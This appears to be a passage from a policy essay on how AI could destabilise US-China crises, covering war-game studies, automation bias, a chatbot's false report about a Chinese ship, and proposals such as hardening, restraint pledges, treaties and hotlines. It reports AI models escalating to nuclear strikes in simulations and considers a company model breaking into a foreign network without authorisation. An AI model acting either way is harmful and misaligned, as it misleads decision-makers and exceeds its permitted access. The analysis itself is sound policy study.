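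An AI adviser could also make a crisis worse by seeming too cautious. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI-led and a human-led American national security council in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The team playing China was more willing to move aggressively against the AI-led council, partly because it thought the American side wanted to minimise confrontation. The human council declined to use force to defend two small Taiwanese-held islands, but it escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that attacking an American satellite was an act of war. Americans played the Chinese team, however, so real Chinese leaders might have read the two councils differently.

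No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows how they would have acted under the same rules. A New York Post headline about the study nevertheless called AI models "bloodthirsty" and more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Human players also used nuclear weapons in some of the Taiwan war games described earlier. A list of moves with many nuclear options probably encourages their use, and so does a rule that makes accidents common. The models also had no cities to lose, no voters and no generals who might refuse an order.

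P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, raises a different objection in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He argues that such games simulate a decision no leader will ever give to a machine. He writes that politicians trust their own judgement too much and autocrats hate to share power. Armies want AI for finding moving targets and managing supplies, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He also points to existing pledges of human control over nuclear use.

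Singer is probably right about handing over the launch decision, though China is unlikely to reveal its most secret nuclear projects in public requests. His claim that leaders won't blindly follow AI advice is less convincing. The commanders who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship apparently didn't know they were relying on a chatbot. Even a president who insisted on making every nuclear decision personally could base one on an AI-written summary.

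Payne's results matter more for AI that advises people, by suggesting options or predicting how an enemy will react, than for AI that controls nuclear weapons, which he doesn't expect anyone to allow. If a model tends to treat a limited nuclear strike as an ordinary move, officials who use it to prepare options may see such strikes on their lists more often. That is a reason to test models before using them this way, but the results provide little evidence about how likely a nuclear war is.

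### People under pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own doubts. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had very little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. Another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet less than two weeks later.

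How readily people over-trust AI depends partly on how much they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with AI help. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. This is worrying for an army that gives chatbots to everyone at once, because many of its staff will soon know just a little about AI. But the participants were members of the public taking a survey, and trained officers might do better.

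People under stress can also ignore correct computer data. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking jet would. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an air attack. Better data from AI would not by itself have saved the airliner.

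*The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin, describes further weaknesses in how people make decisions. People in a hurry rely on quick, emotional judgements. People also feel little more about a million deaths than about a thousand, which Slovic calls psychic numbing. When goals conflict, they tend to choose the one that is easiest to defend, which in a crisis is usually national security. An AI summary that ranked options by the number of enemy missiles destroyed could reinforce this tendency, even if every figure was correct.

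Errors are harder to catch when officers receive too many reports to check. An officer who receives 20 reports a day and spends 15 minutes checking each one needs five hours. If AI helps analysts write ten times as many, the same checks would take 50 hours, so the officer would have to skip most of them or get AI to do them. Several offices may also repeat one chatbot's finding, which makes an error look independently confirmed.

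Enemies can also cause confusion deliberately. Singer writes that China's military has used recent war games to practise distorting what an opponent's AI perceives, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online.

All of these problems get worse when leaders have less time to decide. In October 1962, many of Kennedy's advisers first favoured bombing Cuba, but they had most of a week to reconsider before he announced a blockade. Singer notes that people facing a short deadline tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. He expects AI-enabled hypersonic missiles to cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15–30 minutes to less than 10.

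That seems too strong. Satellites can still detect the hot exhaust of the rocket that launches such a missile, so the first warning may come as early as it does for other missiles. The country under attack loses the later confirmation from ground radar, and for much of the flight it doesn't know where the weapon is going. Leaders might therefore have the same number of minutes but spend most of them unsure what was being attacked.

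Chinese researchers have estimated that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make nuclear decisions to 90 seconds. If Chinese commanders believe this, they may feel they have to decide almost as fast, even if the estimate is wrong and missiles have not become faster.

### Fielding military AI in a hurry

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. According to The Jerusalem Post, the strategy was meant to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models at every classification level. Officials say the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China.

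The Pentagon's principles still require military AI to be reliable and traceable, and require people to exercise judgement over its use. But Schuler reports that different parts of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures, and that no single standard exists for checking what AI produces. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, arguing that the office duplicated other work.

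Short tests are especially bad at finding rare errors. Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 queries. Testers who try 30,000 queries have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they stop after 3,000 to save time, the chance is only 26%, so the chatbot will probably look safe. If three million people then ask it one question a day, it will make about 300 dangerous mistakes daily. Even if users catch 99% of them, they will miss three a day. Most of these would do no harm, but some might concern a rival's ships or missiles.

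The race gives each side a reason to accept this risk. An army that fields a tool a year early has that year's advantage to itself, while a false alarm would harm both sides. Commenting on the ship incident, Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai warned about speed taking precedence over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, in the state-run *Global Times*). He was talking about the American military, but China's faces the same temptation.

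A longer test might not have caught the error over the ship, because testers can't anticipate every question an analyst might ask. The analyst's decision to circulate the answer unchecked was also at least as much to blame as the chatbot's mistake. An army might also learn a tool's weaknesses faster by using it widely on routine peacetime work than by testing it in a laboratory for years.

### Could AI make crises safer?

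People have misread warnings without AI, so AI's performance should be compared with theirs. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted it because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and because ground radars detected nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Well-designed AI could compare sensors this way every time, regardless of who was on duty. But it would have trouble with a kind of false alarm that its designers had never imagined, and nobody can train it on real nuclear attacks.

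AI could also help governments understand each other. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Schneider, whose study found that older models escalated, thinks AI could help diplomats notice their blind spots and assess what an adversary might do. At the time, she was working on a war game in which AI would imitate complex adversaries such as the Chinese leadership. Even an unpredictable model could be useful for this, because some real leaders don't behave like the average player.

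An AI imitation of Xi Jinping would reflect its designers' beliefs about him. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence services feared an American surprise attack and used a much cruder computer model, fed with tens of thousands of pieces of data, to judge the danger. They told officers abroad to look for signs such as lights burning late in government offices. Many officers didn't believe that an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway, which made Moscow more afraid. Modern AI would be far better at explaining such signs, but it could repeat the mistake if its users mainly asked it for evidence of an attack.

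The best argument for AI in a crisis is that it could give leaders more time. Suppose a government has 15 minutes of warning and its staff need 10 of them to work out what the sensors show. If AI cuts that to 2 minutes, the leader has 13 minutes to think instead of 5. But a commander could instead use the 8 minutes saved to strike sooner, and would feel pressure to if the enemy's AI was equally fast. Much of the Pentagon's case for AI is that it will speed up battlefield decisions, such as which targets to hit.

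## What could lower the danger

A government that attacks a rival's AI project expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting. Some proposals would make such an attack less effective or make losing the race less frightening. Others would stop the race or keep a misunderstanding from turning into a war.

### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for AGI in a way that doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it down. They recommend making the American AI industry harder to cripple and developing ways to counter the weapons that a rival's AI makes possible. A rival would then gain little by attacking, and the United States could tolerate a rival's lead. The name echoes a term from nuclear strategy, in which riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond.

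Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, proposes something similar in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal, harden and defend its AI sites, and Washington and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could get away with a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making the threat of first strikes permanent.

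Spreading AI chips across many sites could greatly reduce the incentive to attack them. Suppose 60% of a country's AI chips sit in ten places, and a raid destroys all ten. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, as in the earlier sabotage example, the country makes up for the loss in about six months. If those ten sites hold only 10% of its chips, recovery takes about three weeks, and few governments would risk a war to cause so short a delay. But training a large model across distant sites requires very fast links between them, and companies would rather spend money on chips than on spare power supplies.

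In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state had a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 20% chance later, so attacking was worth 5 and waiting was worth at most 3.7. If its rival's hardening cut the state's chance of winning now to 40%, attacking would be worth only 3, so the state would wait. But if the hardening also convinced the state that its chance later was only 10%, waiting would be worth 2.8, and the state would again do better to attack.

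An unsigned blog review of the Rideout strategy, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises the concern that Beijing might interpret American hardening as preparation for a dash to AGI. The risk probably depends on which measures are used. Spare transformers and backup copies of data make an industry more resilient without making it more threatening, whereas secret underground sites suggest a project with something to hide. Hardening also takes years, so a rival that expects American sites to be out of reach in two years has a reason to strike before then.

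If the United States prepared to survive a Chinese lead in AI, a president would have less reason to bomb a Chinese project. Those preparations would do little for China if it were the one behind. China would need its own ways to survive an American lead, such as more missile submarines, which Washington would probably see as a threat.

Both proposals work best if AI advances gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, because discoveries need testing and factories take time to build. That would give a lagging country time to respond. He wrote before METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration. If the pace keeps rising, the countermeasures could arrive too late. But much of the hardening would still be worth paying for, as Iran's drones showed in the Gulf.

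### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The commitment problem is harder here because different people may be in government by the time the promise matters.

Patell and Guest use a formal model to show why a state can't prove its good intentions by giving up something valuable now. Suppose a state secretly plans to dominate the others and expects to gain 100 by doing so. It would give up 10 to avoid an attack in the meantime, so its rivals learn nothing from the sacrifice. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate would work, but only if the state would lose more than 100. Damage to its reputation probably wouldn't be enough, because a state that dominates the others no longer needs their goodwill.

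They suggest several measures, which differ in what a rival could verify and how long they might last.

| American measure | What a rival could check | Why it might not last |
|---|---|---|
| A public pledge | Only that someone made it | A later president could break it |
| A rule in AI models against violating other countries' sovereignty | Very little, since anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo such training | The next model might lack the rule |
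| A law giving Congress more say over a first strike | The text of the law | Congress could repeal it, or a president could ignore it |
| AI chips kept in a country outside American control | How many chips are there | The United States might outgrow them or take them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The weapons it is allowed to inspect | The United States could secretly build others |

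A law on war powers might not cover a first strike by AI-designed weapons, depending on its wording. A 2014 bill, for example, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Such a strike might meet neither condition.

Keeping American chips abroad is one of the more promising ideas. American companies could still use them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. However, the United States would have to find a host that China trusted, and it would be putting its most valuable hardware where other countries could attack it.

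Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts power to important American military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. They accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. A hacker who faked the signal could disarm the country.

One proposed precedent for an AI agreement is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could start a process that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The deal also shows that such promises may not last, because the United States had abandoned it in 2018 after a change of president.

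A rival could verify limits on hardware more easily than limits on software. Nobody can hide thousands of interceptors in orbit, so a limit on them might reassure China more than any rule built into an AI model. The American and Soviet treaty limiting missile defences lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

A state doesn't have to convince its rivals completely that it will show restraint, because they are unsure about much else. In the bargaining example, the declining state attacked only if it was more than about 64% sure that a drastic shift in power was coming. Suppose China is 90% sure that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, 90% sure that the United States would get it first, and 90% sure that the United States would then use it to dominate China. Multiplying these gives 73%, which is above the threshold, so China would attack. If American measures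 lowered the last figure to 78%, the result would fall to 63% and China would wait.

But if the rival sets the terms of peace, the threshold is only 14%. China would then have to believe the chance of American domination was about 17% or less, and it is hard to see how any pledge could convince it of that.

An American promise of restraint might not have to last long. China is only six to nine months behind, so a few years might be enough for it to catch up. The biggest practical difficulty may be that private companies build the AI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, so a White House pledge that left out the companies would probably not satisfy them.

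### Pausing or sharing development

An agreement to pause, or to build advanced AI together, would prevent any one power from gaining a lead that the others fear. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on LessWrong, argues for a shared AI programme under international oversight, partly because states may recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and the partners would have to agree on who would control the results.

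Each government would also be tempted to cheat. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China both grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. States often cooperate despite this temptation when they expect to deal with each other for years, because a state that cheats now loses cooperation later. That loss is less of a deterrent if cheating might bring a permanent advantage, since the cheater would then no longer care about later cooperation.

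Inspectors would have to catch cheating quickly. Patell and Guest point out that a state would need to show that its known AI models can't or won't do what it has promised to avoid, and that it has no secret ones. Both are hard to prove, and the methods for proving them are still at an early stage.

Inspectors can at least count the chips at a declared site. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having AI chips occasionally record the state of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare the records from a sample of chips with the developer's account. If a developer used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden project, checking 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

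Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, so inspectors would have three months to find a site that used no more power than many ordinary data centres. Tracking chips from the factory would help, but smugglers have already moved many.

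Inspections can also make the inspected state less safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject arms control because the openness needed to prove compliance also reveals their weaknesses. A rival that learns where the chips are also knows where to strike, and an inspector who can examine a model might steal it. Inspections also conflict with Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI sites. A country can probably harden its known sites and still let inspectors in, but it can't hide other sites and expect its rival to believe it has declared them all.

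### Treaties backed by force

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to keep them in monitored facilities. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit.

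The draft caps AI training at 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms kept becoming six times as efficient every year, a developer could stay within the cap and match today's 10²⁶-operation models in less than three years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to check than the cap, because a few people can work on algorithms with little equipment.

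The treaty would let members respond to a forbidden project with steps up to and including military force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

If China and the United States both joined the treaty and complied, they would mainly threaten weaker countries, as Israel and the United States did in Iraq, Syria and Iran. That could be brutal, but it probably wouldn't start a nuclear war. If either refused to join, or cheated, enforcing the treaty would mean attacking a nuclear power's data centres, starting the war that the other remedies are meant to prevent.

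Inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely. In the earlier false-alarm example, cutting the rate of false signs from 10% to 1% raised the chance that an alarm was real from 16% to 65%. Even at the lower rate, a government that bombed after every alarm would be wrong about a third of the time. The threat of force could also cause inspectors to lose access, as they did in Iran after the 2025 bombing.

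Supporters of an agreement enforced by strikes would argue that even a serious risk of war is acceptable because superintelligence might kill everyone. That follows if they are right about the danger and the strikes would work, but a government that doubts either has little reason to sign.

If one side breaks an agreement to pause AI development, the other can resume its own, which is a milder penalty than military force. This would be enough if inspectors caught cheating within weeks, because the cheater would have gained only a few weeks' lead. Governments need the threat of force mostly when detection is slow, which is also when they are least sure what they would be bombing.

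### Hotlines and notice of accidents

Hotlines can keep a government from misreading an accident, though they can't remove a motive for war. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty* in what Israel said was a mistake. Washington used its new hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

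A hotline between rival militaries helps only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

An AI hotline would be most useful if a company's model broke into a foreign network by accident. In the earlier example of an intrusion during a crisis, the chance of a deliberate attack started at 95%. Records that were ten times as likely to exist after an accident as after an attack lowered it only to 67%, while records a hundred times as likely would lower it to 17%. Records handed over after the victim complains may not be that convincing, since an attacker could prepare them in advance. A warning sent before the victim notices anything is much better evidence of an accident, because an attacker wants to stay hidden.

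The United States and the Soviet Union set a useful precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents that could lead to an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Companies and governments would dislike a similar rule for AI, because companies would have to tell their government at once when a model gained unauthorised access to a system, and the American or Chinese government would have to admit it to the other.

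### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Two months earlier, 60 countries had backed the same principle at a conference in Seoul. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United States, Britain and France signed, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). American law also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers.

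The pledge is easy for leaders to make because they don't want to hand over the decision anyway, but it doesn't address most of the danger. A person approved the operation against the Chinese ship in 2026, yet aircraft still took off because of a chatbot's mistake. Daryl Kimball complains in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that governments haven't agreed on what human control means or how to enforce it.

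*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls for civilian and military authorities to be able to audit the data and logic of any AI that supports nuclear decisions. That would be a good rule within one country, but no nuclear power is likely to let a rival look inside its command system. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* concluded that robust verification doesn't appear practical in the short term.

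Governments can take some of these steps alone. APLN, a network of security specialists in the Asia-Pacific, joined other networks in recommending that nuclear states review their own safeguards against false warnings and unauthorised or mistaken launches (APLN, 2026). Such reviews need no treaty or verification. A good review would establish whether officers can tell which parts of a warning came from a chatbot, and who checks those parts.

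Kimball also wants the nuclear powers to discuss automated "firebreaks" that stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, and to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up prompt retaliation would probably do the most good, because leaders would have time to discover a mistake. But they would have to trust that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to retaliate later. China appears to be moving towards launch on warning instead, partly because it doubts that enough of its own would survive.

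In July 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others met in Rome and adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear war. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a 2025 declaration in Chicago contained more specific proposals. Such declarations can bring the issue to leaders' attention, but they do not bind governments.

### What the leaders agreed in 2026

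Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China afterwards announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date for it, and Washington had issued no matching statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Salát points out in *Much Ado About Nothing* that the two sides signed no agreements and issued no joint statement. Fudan University (2026), however, credited the meeting with moving AI into a more practical framework for strategic dialogue.

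When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China set up an AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China's State Council called it AI, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

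According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the U.S.-China agreement didn't settle which incidents would justify using the telephone line or what each side would have to report. Those details matter more than the line itself, because if each government can decide for itself what counts as an incident, it will be tempted to keep quiet about the embarrassing ones.

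China also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). This may be the more useful promise, since a clash near Taiwan is more likely than one started by a rogue AI model. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It makes sense for the Treasury to lead talks about trade and chips, but the hardest questions about AI and nuclear weapons are the armed forces' responsibility.

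Eight days later, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms control talks, although New START had expired nine months earlier. China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin admitted that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

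The declaration covered four areas, none of which was AI (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). The leaders therefore missed an easy chance to bring Russia into the pledge Biden and Xi had made. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good.

Press accounts of the three meetings mention no promise to leave each other's data centres alone, no limits on sabotage and no inspections, probably because the two governments had barely begun talking about AI. The results so far could help only with accidents and misunderstandings, and they give a government that fears permanent subordination no new reason to wait.

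### A narrower agreement on AI and nuclear weapons

Perry World House thinks AI in nuclear forces may be a better subject for agreement than AI or nuclear weapons as a whole. In November 2026 it launched a project to find measures that Beijing, various political leaders in Washington and the other nuclear powers might accept. It argues that old-style treaties are unlikely to work among three rivals, but that worry about AI has created some momentum for cooperation.

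Fast technical change, governments' wish to keep their options open and the role of private companies could make any agreement short-lived, but arguably people often exaggerate these obstacles. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would still be relevant for years. Private companies also publish some of their standards and testing practices, which negotiators can refer to without exposing military secrets.

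The argument about slow absorption is convincing for nuclear command networks, which governments change cautiously. It is much weaker for ordinary intelligence work, where the Pentagon is introducing AI quickly. The false report on the Chinese ship came from that kind of work. An agreement that covered only the launch system would leave out the tools most likely to mislead the person in charge of it. Extending it to those tools would be difficult because neither country could check which chatbots the other's analysts were using.
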